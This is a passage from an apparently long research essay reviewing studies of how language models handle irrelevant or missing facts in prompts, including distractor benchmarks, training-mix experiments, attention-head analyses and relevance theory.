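Training a model to rely more on context can make it worse in other ways. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that further tuning Vicuna-7B, a chat model made from Llama, on tasks that depend on a supplied text made its answers more faithful to that text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The scores fell partly because the answers became shorter, but they also fell considerably among answers of similar length. Developers who want a generally helpful assistant may therefore choose a mix of training tasks that makes the model rely on context less than it could.

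### Distractors proper

Most of these studies measure context reliance, and together they are evidence against the claim that tuning generally makes models rely more on their context. Tuned models usually accepted false statements no more often than base models did, and often much less. The exceptions, such as Qwen3-8B and the models trained with relevant documents, suggest that whether tuning increases or decreases reliance depends on the training data.

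Tests in which the context contradicts what a model learned in training leave the assumption that all context matters largely untested. A model can reject the claim that London is the capital of France because it conflicts with its training, but a detail such as Julie's class having 28 pupils creates no such conflict, even when it is irrelevant to the question.

None of these comparisons tested a base model and its tuned version on distractors such as irrelevant sentences added to word problems. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that irrelevant passages resembling the question lowered the accuracy of three open models by more than 10%, with Qwen3-8B falling from 71% to 59%. But this test didn't compare any of the models with its base or tuned counterpart, so it can't show whether tuning made them easier to distract.

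The GSM-IC results of Shi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Adding irrelevant sentences to the problems lowered accuracy by 22.6 points for code-davinci-002 but by only 11.6 for text-davinci-003, which had further training with human feedback. This is the opposite of what we would expect if such training taught models to assume that all context matters. However, this is only one pair of old models, and they may have differed in other ways. Text-davinci-003 was also worse at the original problems, so it had less accuracy to lose.

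A proper test would have to account for the fact that base models usually solve fewer problems to begin with. Suppose a base model solves 60 of 100 problems, but 45 when distractors are added, while its tuned version drops from 90 to 72. The tuned model looks more distractible if we compare points lost (18 against 15), but the base model does if we compare the share of original accuracy kept (75% against 80%).

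Researchers could avoid this by using only problems that both the base and tuned versions reliably solve without the distractor, then adding the distractor and counting the answers that use it. Both versions would need the same worked examples, because a base model may not follow a bare instruction. Researchers should also test the tuned version with and without its chat template, because the template changed the results in both Wang's and Cuconasu's experiments.

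## Experiments that change what the training tasks contain

Researchers can test how training prompts affect a model by training copies of it with the same procedure on different mixes of tasks. If the copies then treat their context differently, the mix is responsible. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it can't single out the effect of the prompts, because the two differ in too many other ways. Training copies on different mixes is therefore the most direct test of the second premise, that training on purposive prompts teaches a model to use whatever its context contains.

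### Problems that lack a needed fact

Julie's problem comes from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 solvable maths problems, many of them from contests. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, set 300 aside and used the rest to train four open models by reinforcement learning. (A different Shi led the work on GSM-IC.) They then repeated the training after replacing 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems with unanswerable ones.

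OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions. It could delete a fact that the solution needs, make a fact vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question. In Julie's problem, for example, deleting her speaking rate makes it impossible to calculate the word count.

Another problem starts with consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard. Somebody erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem says that the numbers start at 1, so they run to 69 and the erased number is 7. Without that fact, other answers also fit. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers, worked out that they ran from 27 to 44, and answered 37. After training on a mixed set, the same model wrote that the first number and the count were both unknown, and answered "I don't know".

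Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer to a solvable problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. When every training problem is solvable, "I don't know" always gets a reward of 0, so training can only discourage it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after training on solvable problems alone.

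The table compares training on solvable problems alone with training on the 10% mix. All figures are percentages, and the refusal rates are for 246 unanswerable contest problems that people had checked.

| Model | Refusals: solvable only | Refusals: 10% mix | GSM8K accuracy: solvable only | GSM8K accuracy: 10% mix | 2023 contest accuracy: solvable only | 2023 contest accuracy: 10% mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
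| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 57 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 73 | 90 | 88 | 55 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 75 | 83 | 79 | 15 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 57 | 47 |

The mix lowered accuracy on solvable problems, mostly by one to five points and by more on the 2023 contest. That contest has only 40 problems, so even a seven-point loss is about three problems. Some of the loss may come from models refusing problems they could have solved, but the accuracy figures don't separate refusals from wrong answers.

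When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's refusal rate barely changed, although the model lost as much accuracy on the contest as any other. At 30%, its average refusal rate over three tests of unanswerable problems rose from about 15% to 90%. A likely reason is that a model that almost never replies "I don't know" will seldom do so on the few problems that reward it, so training has little to reinforce.

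The incentive to refuse also depends on the share of unanswerable problems. Suppose a model solves 60% of solvable problems and never refuses. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, its average reward is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and learning to refuse correctly would raise that to 0.64. If 1% are unanswerable, the same skill would add only 0.01. In the experiment, a 1% share made little difference to any of the four models.

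The training data were imperfect, but most of the models still learned from them. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems by hand and judged about 87% correct. The rest were presumably still solvable or obviously broken.

The change also carried over to questions outside maths. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 9% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, after the standard training and 99% after the mix. Shi, Zhao and Song conclude that the models learned to reason about what they don't know. But a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on this test, and they didn't test answerable factual questions to rule out that kind of blanket refusal. The results on solvable problems do rule it out for maths.

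This experiment concerns the sufficiency assumption, because the altered problems contain too little information. None of the five kinds of alteration adds an irrelevant fact, so a model could learn to refuse Julie's problem when her speaking rate is missing and still deduct 28 minutes for her pupils when the rate is given.

The two assumptions may nevertheless have the same source. A tidy exam problem includes every fact the solver needs and no others, so training on such problems gives a model no reason to check for missing facts or ignore irrelevant ones. The experiment shows that the lack of problems with missing facts matters. This makes a similar effect for irrelevant facts more plausible but doesn't demonstrate one.

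### Examples and passages that always help

In other experiments, researchers varied how useful the context was during training. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly to translate English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi or German. Each training prompt gave up to five example sentences with their translations before the sentence to translate. They picked the examples at random from the training data for one copy of each model, and for another they used a search program to find the examples that shared the most words with the sentence to translate.

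The copies trained with random examples learned to ignore them. Their accuracy hardly rose when a test prompt included a closely related example, and on such prompts they did worse than copies trained without examples. The copies trained with similar examples made good use of a close match but were weaker when nothing in the prompt resembled the sentence.

Sometimes they copied the translation from an unrelated example. One model, asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian, returned the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", the first example in the prompt. Another, asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into Tamil, returned the translation of an example about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison. Those two English sentences had little in common except the word "Iraq".

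The second premise would predict these errors, since the models used irrelevant material after training in which the material provided had usually helped. But Malu and colleagues selected these two cases, and they describe the overall rise in copying as mild. To measure copying systematically, they used prompts in which they had shuffled the translations so that none matched its sentence. They treat this measure as a stress test because no model would receive such a prompt in normal use.

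A further experiment gives better evidence. The researchers added a paraphrase of every training sentence, with the correct translation, to the pool from which the search program chose. During training, the model then nearly always had the answer in its context. It did well on test sentences that came with a close match, but its accuracy on the others fell sharply. Training put little pressure on the model to learn to translate, because it could get the translation from the context.

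Mixing the two kinds of training prompt largely solved both problems. In the best mix, half the prompts had random examples, a quarter had similar ones, and a quarter had one similar example among random ones. In a small share of the prompts, the researchers also replaced an example with a paraphrase of the target.

The prompts with one similar example among random ones most resemble a request that contains an idle fact, because the model has to use part of the context and ignore the rest. Malu and colleagues argue that a model trained without them could learn only to switch between trusting the whole context and ignoring all of it. But in their own comparison, a mix without those prompts did just as well once they removed the paraphrases. They suggest that the similar examples already varied in similarity, which may have served the same purpose.

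*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) tested training in which relevant context was always present. The researchers took about 29,000 instruction-tuning examples and kept only those that came with a relevant passage. They trained two copies of each of three base models, one on the instructions and responses alone and the other with the passage placed just before the response. For the second copy, they computed the loss only on the response.

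The copies trained with passages did better than the ordinary ones on 11 question-answering tests where passages were available. The average score rose from 52.9% to 59.2% for Llama 2 7B, from 57.7% to 61.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 60.2% to 66.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. On a test whose passages contradict common knowledge, the gain averaged about 15 points across the three models. When tested without passages, the same copies did about as well as the ordinary ones or worse.

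So training in which the context was always relevant did increase context reliance. The paper attributes this to the model gradually forgetting some of its stored knowledge, which it no longer needs when the facts are always in front of it. It also reports that these models gave more attention to the passage while answering, whereas the ordinary copies attended more to what they had already written.

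Goyal and colleagues proposed that a model learns to use context from examples whose answers it doesn't already know, such as the one about Emmy's violin, but it isn't clear that this is right. In *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision*, the copies trained on passages about newly invented facts did worst, averaging 49.1% accuracy compared with 59.2% for those trained on the original passages. However, a model could lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to how much it relies on its context.

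The only evidence about irrelevant text comes from varying the number of retrieved passages. The copy trained with passages was more accurate than the ordinary one at every number, but its lead shrank as the researchers added more. They suggest that irrelevant passages misled this copy more easily because it relied strongly on context, which would be an instance of the relevance assumption. But the lead may also have shrunk because some of the extra passages contained the answer and helped the ordinary copy more. Because the copy trained with passages stayed ahead, its training helped it more than any added distraction hurt it.

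### Problems in which unused quantities are normal

The training set in *Physics of Language Models* is the opposite of a purposive one, because its problems routinely include quantities that the answer doesn't need. A program first decides which quantities exist and how each depends on the others. It then writes one sentence for each, shuffles the sentences, and picks one quantity to ask about. (All the sums use remainders after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small.)

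In one example, six sentences describe the rooms and bags at two schools, and the question is how many backpacks Central High has. Two of the sentences give the numbers of studios at Riverview High. The reference solution uses only the other four to get the answer, 16.

A model could also answer correctly by computing every quantity until it reached the one in the question. The trained models almost never did this, even on problems that needed more steps than any they had trained on.

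To see how the models avoided this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state just after it had read the question, whether the answer depended on a given quantity. On problems as long as the longest in training, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time. So the models had computed which quantities mattered before they wrote anything.

When a replaced question led the models to include unneeded quantities, the classifier had usually predicted, wrongly, that those quantities were necessary. The extra steps therefore seem to come from misjudging which facts matter, rather than from a rule that every fact must appear in the solution. The models also tracked how the unneeded quantities depended on one another, so a model can leave a fact out of its answer without disregarding it internally.

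None of this shows what would happen if the training problems contained no unused quantities. To find out, the researchers would have needed to train a second model on the same kind of problems with every unused quantity removed, and then test both models on problems that contain unused quantities.

### How far distractors lower scores on NoisyBench

Researchers have also added distractors to the training of models that people actually use. The main example, *Lost in the Noise*, begins with a benchmark, NoisyBench, which measures how badly distractors affect models before any such training. It combines 11 existing tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use, with 2,766 questions in all. Each question appears alone and with three kinds of distractor:

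- **Random documents:** 100 passages with no connection to the question.
- **Random chats:** 20 unrelated conversations between people and a chatbot.
- **Hard negatives:** text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it.

The average scores were as follows.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
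| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Every model did worse with every kind of distractor. Giving the models tools such as a search program and a calculator raised their scores on questions without distractors but lowered their scores on questions with distractors.

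The averages exaggerate some of the falls because they are harmonic means of 11 scores, and one score near zero can pull down the whole average. The largest fall, from 32.4 to 6.3, is about 81%. Much of it comes from a single test of tool use, on which the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%.

The scoring could also hide distraction. On most of the tests, the researchers counted a question as correct if any of the model's attempts, usually eight, succeeded. A model whose chance of success fell from 90% to 30% per attempt would still have about a 94% chance of at least one success in eight. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 4.5 points on competition maths with hard negatives, although it fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test of questions that draw on several documents.

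The objection that critics raised against GSM-NoOp could also be raised against the hard negatives. Language models wrote many of them, and a language model checked that they didn't change the answers. The check removed only 2.7% of the examples, far less than either judge rejected in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. The distractors differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a looser check could have left in more ambiguous ones. Random documents and chats are clearly irrelevant, so the drops they caused are harder to dispute.

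### Training with distractors added

The researchers then built a training set called NoisyInstruct from a public collection of NVIDIA's training prompts, which covers maths, code, science, conversation and safety. Each question could appear alone, with a helpful hint, with a distractor, or with both. The distractors were of the same three kinds as in the benchmark but came from other sources.

They trained three open models on this set in three ways. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate an answer together with the information that supported it. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, another language model judged whether the final answer was right. A third version added the researchers' own Rationale-Aware Reward, given for picking out the helpful information while reasoning.

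| Model | Distractor | Before training | Supervised training | Outcome reward | Outcome reward plus researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 (as printed) |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chats | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
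| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chats | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chats | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The 55.5 is almost certainly a mistake. The harmonic mean of the 11 scores in its row is about 44.6, and even their ordinary average is only 51.0. With the corrected figure, the researchers' own reward raised Qwen3-4B's score with random documents by about 25%, not the 55.4% they report. The paper has at least one other similar error. The researchers write that random distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias from 94.0 to 60.5, but the results table gives 60.5 for hard negatives and 90.0 for random documents.

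Supervised training made the models worse in eight of the nine settings. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing skills. That fits the scores, which fell on nearly every test. With random documents, for example, Qwen3-4B dropped from 18.7 to 11.3 on competition maths and from 60.4 to 28.7 on a test that requires combining facts from several passages.

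The outcome reward helped in eight of the nine settings, but the gains for the largest model were under one point. Qwen3-4B's improvement with random documents also doesn't seem to reflect much better resistance to distractors. Its scores rose in maths, science and tool use but fell on all three tests of answering from documents, which require separating relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Ordinary practice at solving problems might have produced the same pattern.

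*Lost in the Noise* reports that the trained models often earned the outcome reward without filtering out the irrelevant material, because that reward does not score the reasoning. The additional reward addresses this by checking an intermediate step. With it, the share of reasoning traces that followed a distractor fell steadily during training. That share comes closer to measuring the assumption that all context matters than any of the scores do.

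The table has no results for a model trained on the same questions without the distractors. Any improvement or loss could therefore come from the questions, the reward or the distractors.

### Why a failed fix doesn't rule out the cause

Supervised training on NoisyInstruct didn't help in most cases, but that isn't necessarily evidence against the second premise. If models overuse irrelevant facts because their training prompts contained so few, one might expect adding some to help. However, an intervention can fail for reasons unrelated to what caused the habit.

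One possible reason is that the models received too little of the changed training. In Shi, Zhao and Song's experiments, a 10% share had almost no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but a 30% share showed that the mix of problems does affect refusals. A single pass through a training set that covers many subjects may likewise be too little to change a habit that a model acquired over much longer training.

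Another possible reason is that the intervention damages other abilities. When a model forgets how to solve competition problems, its scores fall even if it has become better at ignoring distractors. The intervention can also use the wrong kind of distractor. Learning to ignore 100 random documents might not teach a model to ignore one stray sentence in a short request, where the format gives no sign that anything is irrelevant.

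If a model stopped using irrelevant facts after training on problems that contained them, this would show that training can remove the habit, but not that the original training tasks caused it. The base model could have learned the habit from ordinary text, and training problems without irrelevant facts could have left it unchanged.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure how often a model uses idle facts before training, after training on purposive problems alone, and after training on a mix in which some problems contain an idle fact. Shi, Zhao and Song took the equivalent measurements for refusals. Refusals fell below their starting level after training on solvable problems alone, and rose well above it after training on a mix of solvable and unsolvable problems. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of cause than the others, although it concerns a different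 assumption.

The same design could test the effect of irrelevant facts with little change. The researchers could replace 10% or 30% of the solvable problems with versions that include an extra fact, such as Julie's 28 pupils. The right answers would stay the same, so the reward rule wouldn't need to change. The researchers would also have to read the answers, not just mark them right or wrong.

Suppose the model used the extra fact in 20% of its answers before training. If that rose to 35% after training on purposive problems alone, those problems would have strengthened the habit, as the second premise claims. If it stayed at 20% after that training and fell to 5% only after training on the mix, then adding idle facts to training would reduce the habit, but their absence from the purposive problems would not have caused it.

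## Other explanations: ordinary text, attention and good guessing

The third premise is that training prompts add something to what a model had already learned from ordinary text. But the relevance assumption could come from that text alone. It could also be a side effect of attention, which lets any part of the context influence the answer. Some models may be unable to tell which facts matter. Or using every fact may be a sensible guess about what people want.

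### Readers expect a point

The philosopher Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people normally cooperate when they talk and expect each other's remarks to suit the purpose of the exchange. He expressed this expectation as a set of maxims, including "Be relevant". For example, someone mixing a cake doesn't expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be useful later.

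Listeners rely on this expectation to work out what a speaker means. In one of Grice's examples, A asks how a friend is getting on at the bank where he works. B replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B hasn't called the friend dishonest, but A will look for a reason B mentioned prison, and may decide that the friend is likely to give in to temptation.

Another of Grice's maxims is that speakers should not give more information than the exchange requires. Grice wasn't sure this maxim was necessary, but he noted that surplus information can mislead hearers, who may think it has some particular point. If the remark about the five small kiwis had no purpose, somebody who subtracts them from Oliver's total has been misled in this way.

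In *Relevance Theory* (2004), the linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber reach a similar conclusion without the maxims. They define a remark as more relevant the more worthwhile conclusions it yields and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose Mary is allergic to chicken and asks her host what is on the menu. He could say that it is chicken, or that either it is chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46. Both answers tell her the same thing, but the second is less relevant because she has to do the sum first. They argue that anyone who deliberately attracts another person's attention conveys that the message is worth the effort. They call this the presumption of optimal relevance, and it applies even when the speaker is deceptive or incompetent.

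School mathematics explicitly teaches students to expect that all the information in a problem matters. George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), a well-known guide for students and teachers, lists "Did you use all the data?" among the questions a solver should ask.

A network trained on text by writers who expect context to matter will predict that text better if it picks up the same expectation. The web also contains menus, advertisements and rambling anecdotes, so details in ordinary text probably serve a purpose less often than details in an exam, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

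If ordinary text fully explains the assumption, base models should use irrelevant facts about as often as the assistants trained from them. They should also use a remark more often when a reader could see a reason for it, and a stray word should have little effect.

One experiment suggests that an assistant treats separate remarks as connected. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, then inserted a sentence without saying how it related to the instruction. After being told that "letter" meant "mouse", the model favoured "letter" to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". When a sentence about a mouse eating crumbs came in between, it went back to "mouse". Such sentences had little effect without the instruction, and across 870 word pairs their effect depended on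 how they related to it.

A person might also treat the sentence as a comment on the instruction, since it used one of the two words in question and so wasn't irrelevant. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested only this tuned model, so the result can't show whether the behaviour came from ordinary text or from later training.

### How irrelevant text interferes inside the model

A model's attention heads draw on all the earlier text, so any sentence in the context can affect the answer, whether or not it serves a purpose. Researchers have found that a word becomes more likely in a model's answer just because it appeared earlier, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, a model asked which country Tokyo is in gives "France" a higher probability if the context includes "Paris is part of France".

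Liu and Chu's *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this for whole sentences in 26 models. It compared the average log-probability per token of a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" with and without that sentence before the question. A difference of 2.42 means that each token became about 11 times more probable on average (e^2.42 ≈ 11).

They compared the base and tuned versions of three model families. The table shows this difference as "copying", along with the percentage of factual questions the model answered correctly when the question was asked alone and when it followed a true statement about something else.

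| Model | Copying | Correct, question alone (%) | Correct, after the statement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 2.42 | 57.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 2.32 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 2.11 | 79.4 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 2.14 | 79.2 | 73.0 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 1.67 | 67.4 | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 1.48 | 80.8 | 81.4 |

Tuning hardly changed the copying but greatly reduced the harm to the answers, the opposite of what the third premise implies. But the base models' drops in accuracy probably overstate their distractibility. A base model that reads a statement followed by a question may continue with more statements or questions instead of answering, and Gemma's 7.6% looks more like a change of format than a loss of geographical knowledge.

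Opinions gave a less consistent result. Liu and Chu put an opinion on one subject, such as immigrant neighbours, before a question on another, such as the importance of family, and checked whether the model still took the same side as it did without the opinion. Tuned Llama and Mistral models kept to their side more often than their base versions, but the tuned Gemma did so less often. The researchers judged which side an answer took by its similarity to two prepared statements, which is a crude measure. Still, this test is closer to everyday advice than the one with capital cities, and it does not clearly support the premise.

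Other researchers have looked for the attention heads responsible. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied five base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. In their running example, "Computers are useful" comes before "The capital of Germany is". The added sentence names no rival capital, but it lowers the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1. (Logits are the scores that a network converts into probabilities. A fall of 1 in a word's logit divides its odds relative to any other word by about 2.7.) A sentence that gives the answer raises the logit for "Berlin" by 4.8.

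The experimenters ranked the heads by how much each one attended to the irrelevant sentence while contributing less to the right answer. In the highest-ranked heads, the information read from that sentence mostly promoted words like "Computers". Support for "Berlin" fell because the same heads passed on less from the question. The effect on "Berlin" stopped growing once the irrelevant text reached about 50 tokens, although the experimenters tried up to 300. That counts against the simplest version of the objection in *Ingest*, that irrelevant text harms the answer by diluting attention, since more text should then do more harm.

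The same study tested whether these heads matter in longer tasks. One irrelevant sentence in a GSM-IC problem cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66% to 38% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64% to 47%. The researchers then blocked about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context as the model produced each new token. Accuracy rose to 51% for Mistral and 59% for Llama, recovering 46% and 71% of the loss. The researchers had chosen the heads using simple factual questions, so the recovery suggests that the heads do something similar across tasks.

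Averaged over four kinds of task, the method recovered 57% of the lost accuracy. That average depends on which conditions it includes. For questions on medical abstracts, recovery was 63% in the main results but 45% in the conditions where the researchers had tried every method. The effect of a short unrelated statement also differed between models, raising the right answer's score by about 0.5 on average in Qwen2.5-7B and lowering it in the other four.

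Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, put a true fact about a similar item before each prompt, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before "The capital of China is". The prompts covered 19 relations, from countries and capitals to tools and tasks. In 1,722 of 2,280 test cases, the added fact reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by at least 0.5 logits. The average reduction in those cases was 3.86, which cuts the odds in favour of the right answer by a factor of about 47.

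Switching off 80 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads restored 146% of the right answer's lost lead on average, making the lead larger than it was without the distractor. Switching off random sets of 80 heads didn't help. The same 80 heads worked across all four families of relations, and Zheng and Shi report similar results with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. However, their distractor looks like a worked example. After one line about a capital, another city is a reasonable prediction, and the model may have gone too far in copying the pattern.

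*The Intrusion Pathway* found that none of its top 20 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B were among 36 that earlier researchers had linked to copying. Copying a word from the context and losing track of the right answer may therefore be partly separate problems, and a model could overcome one without the other.

If attention fully explained the interference, base and tuned models would show it about equally, and changing the training tasks wouldn't remove it. The base models in these studies do show it, so instruction tuning can't be its only source. But the network's design doesn't make it inevitable. The small models in *Physics of Language Models* had attention heads, and after training on problems with many unused quantities, they almost never computed a quantity that the answer didn't need.

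An attention head's behaviour depends on learned weights, so finding the head doesn't show what kind of training produced that behaviour. *The Intrusion Pathway* makes no claim about the training origins of its heads. Ordinary text or the training prompts could produce the habit through attention. Researchers could test this by finding the interfering heads in a base model, training one copy on prompts that include irrelevant facts and another on prompts that don't, and measuring whether the heads attend more to irrelevant text in the second copy.

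### Whether the error shrinks as models improve

If models use irrelevant facts because they can't recognise them as irrelevant, the error should become rarer as models become more capable. Training on prompts whose details are included for a reason, by contrast, could leave even a capable model with the habit of using facts it could have recognised as irrelevant.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how much context raises the score of a wrong word in base models from two older families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. The Cerebras-GPT models ranged from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. For each type of context they fitted *E* = *aN*^*b*, where *E* is the increase in score and *N* is the size of the model. A positive *b* means that the increase grows with model size, and doubling the size multiplies it by 2^*b*. The last two columns of the table convert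 their exponents into the change for each doubling.

| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | *b* in Cerebras-GPT | Change per doubling, Cerebras-GPT | Change per doubling, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 | −20% | −16% |
| Related: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | −0.14 | −9% | −6% |
| Irrelevant: "The water is warm." | +0.09 | +7% | +6% |
| Random: "Calculator." | +0.22 | +16% | +12% |

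The pull of a false statement fell by about three-quarters, from 9.69 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 2.30 in the largest, but the pull toward repeating a random word more than doubled, from 0.82 to 1.97. Increasing model size alone didn't eliminate the interference.

The stronger pull, a gain of 1.97, may never produce a wrong answer, because "Calculator" starts far behind "Berlin" and the right answer's score also rises with model size. Even the largest of these models is small and old compared with a current assistant.

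Results for newer model families differ somewhat. Liu and Chu found that the tendency to repeat a sentence from the context fell with size, from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The tendency to repeat a false statement rose slightly, whereas Kukreja, Sah and colleagues found that the influence of false statements fell steeply. The studies may disagree because one measured a single word and the other a whole sentence. In larger models, the context also did more to raise the probability of sentences on a similar topic that weren't in it, so a large model may repeat an irrelevant remark less but still let it affect its answer.

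Accuracy is a more direct test of whether capability helps. *The Intrusion Pathway* includes a version of GSM-IC that scores only the first token of the answer. The added sentence lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 5.0 points at 7 billion parameters, 7.8 at 32 billion and 6.0 at 72 billion. The largest solved 90% of the original problems and the smallest 69%, but all three kept between 91% and 93% of their accuracy, so being better at the problems didn't make them better at ignoring the added sentence. Llama-3.1-70B lost 17 points.

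Newer assistants do better. OpenAI's o1-preview lost far less accuracy on GSM-NoOp than the small models, and the recent models in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* lost almost nothing on clearly irrelevant remarks. Those models differ in training as well as size, so the improvement could come from either. Inability can explain part of the error in older and smaller models, but it doesn't fit well with Claude Opus 4's trace on the counting puzzle, where the model reached the right answer before it went back for the unused percentages.

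A cleaner test would be to ask a model to mark each fact in a problem as relevant or irrelevant, then have it solve the same problem in a separate conversation. Suppose it uses the class size in 20 of 100 problems like Julie's, but had marked the class size as irrelevant in 15 of those 20. Inability to recognize irrelevant facts could then explain at most five of the errors. The training-data argument is one possible explanation for the other 15.

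### When using every fact is the right guess

Perhaps the models are guessing well. According to Wilson and Sperber, a hearer tries the easiest interpretations first and stops at the first one that makes the remark worth hearing. They say this interpretation may be wrong, but a rational hearer can't do better without evidence to the contrary. In the kiwi problem, the easiest way to make sense of the remark about small kiwis is to suppose that they don't count. A solver who reads the problem that way will answer 185, and somebody who mentioned the small ones in a shop might well have meant that they shouldn't be counted.

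The same account also implies that using a fact becomes an error when only an invented story can make it relevant. The number of pupils, 28, has no obvious bearing on the length of a speech. To use it, a solver has to invent a question session, assume that it comes out of the same slot and give each pupil a minute. Wilson and Sperber allow for hearers who abandon the expectation of relevance, and a sensible reader would abandon it here.

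Recent models ignore plainly irrelevant remarks and use ambiguous ones, which fits this explanation. It also fits the earlier calculation of the odds that a fact matters, which assumes a model shaped by its training prompts. The two explanations differ when the model has evidence that nobody chose to include the fact. Wilson and Sperber describe somebody whose empty glass happens to be in view. An observer may conclude that the person might like a drink. If the person waves the glass, the observer can conclude that they *would* like one. The glass is equally empty in both cases, but the person is using it to communicate only in the second.

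Researchers could give a model the same sentence twice, once as part of a user's message and once labelled as the output of an automatic search. A model that was guessing well would rely on the sentence less in the second case, while a model that had learned a general rule to use everything would treat both alike. The test could use Weston and Sukhbaatar's sentence about Saratoga.

Good guessing also doesn't explain some of the evidence. Models did worse when given the sentence "Computers are useful" or the 100 random documents of NoisyBench, yet no reader would take the first as a hint about the capital of Germany or look for a purpose in the second. Interference through attention explains these cases more easily than any theory about what the writer meant.

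Whether to use a doubtful fact depends on how likely it is to be relevant and how much harm each mistake would do. Let *U* be the harm from using an irrelevant fact and *I* the harm from ignoring a relevant one. If the fact is relevant with probability *p*, the average harm is (1 − *p*)*U* from using it and *pI* from ignoring it. Using the fact is therefore better on average when *p* is greater than *U* / (*U* + *I*).

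In an exam, both mistakes lose the same mark, so the threshold is one half. In advice, one mistake can be much worse than the other. If somebody planning a dinner mentions a guest's nut allergy, leaving out a needed warning might be 20 times as bad as including an unnecessary one, so the warning is worth including even if the probability that it's needed is only 1 in 21, or about 5%. A painful subject makes an unnecessary mention worse, which raises the threshold. An assistant that mentions every fact behaves as if *U*, the harm of an unnecessary mention, were always close to zero.

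An assistant also has choices that a pupil with one answer box doesn't have. It can answer that Oliver has 190 kiwis and add that the total would be 185 without the small ones, or it can ask whether to count them. Giving 185 without mentioning the guess is a fault even when the guess is reasonable, because the user can't see what the assistant assumed.

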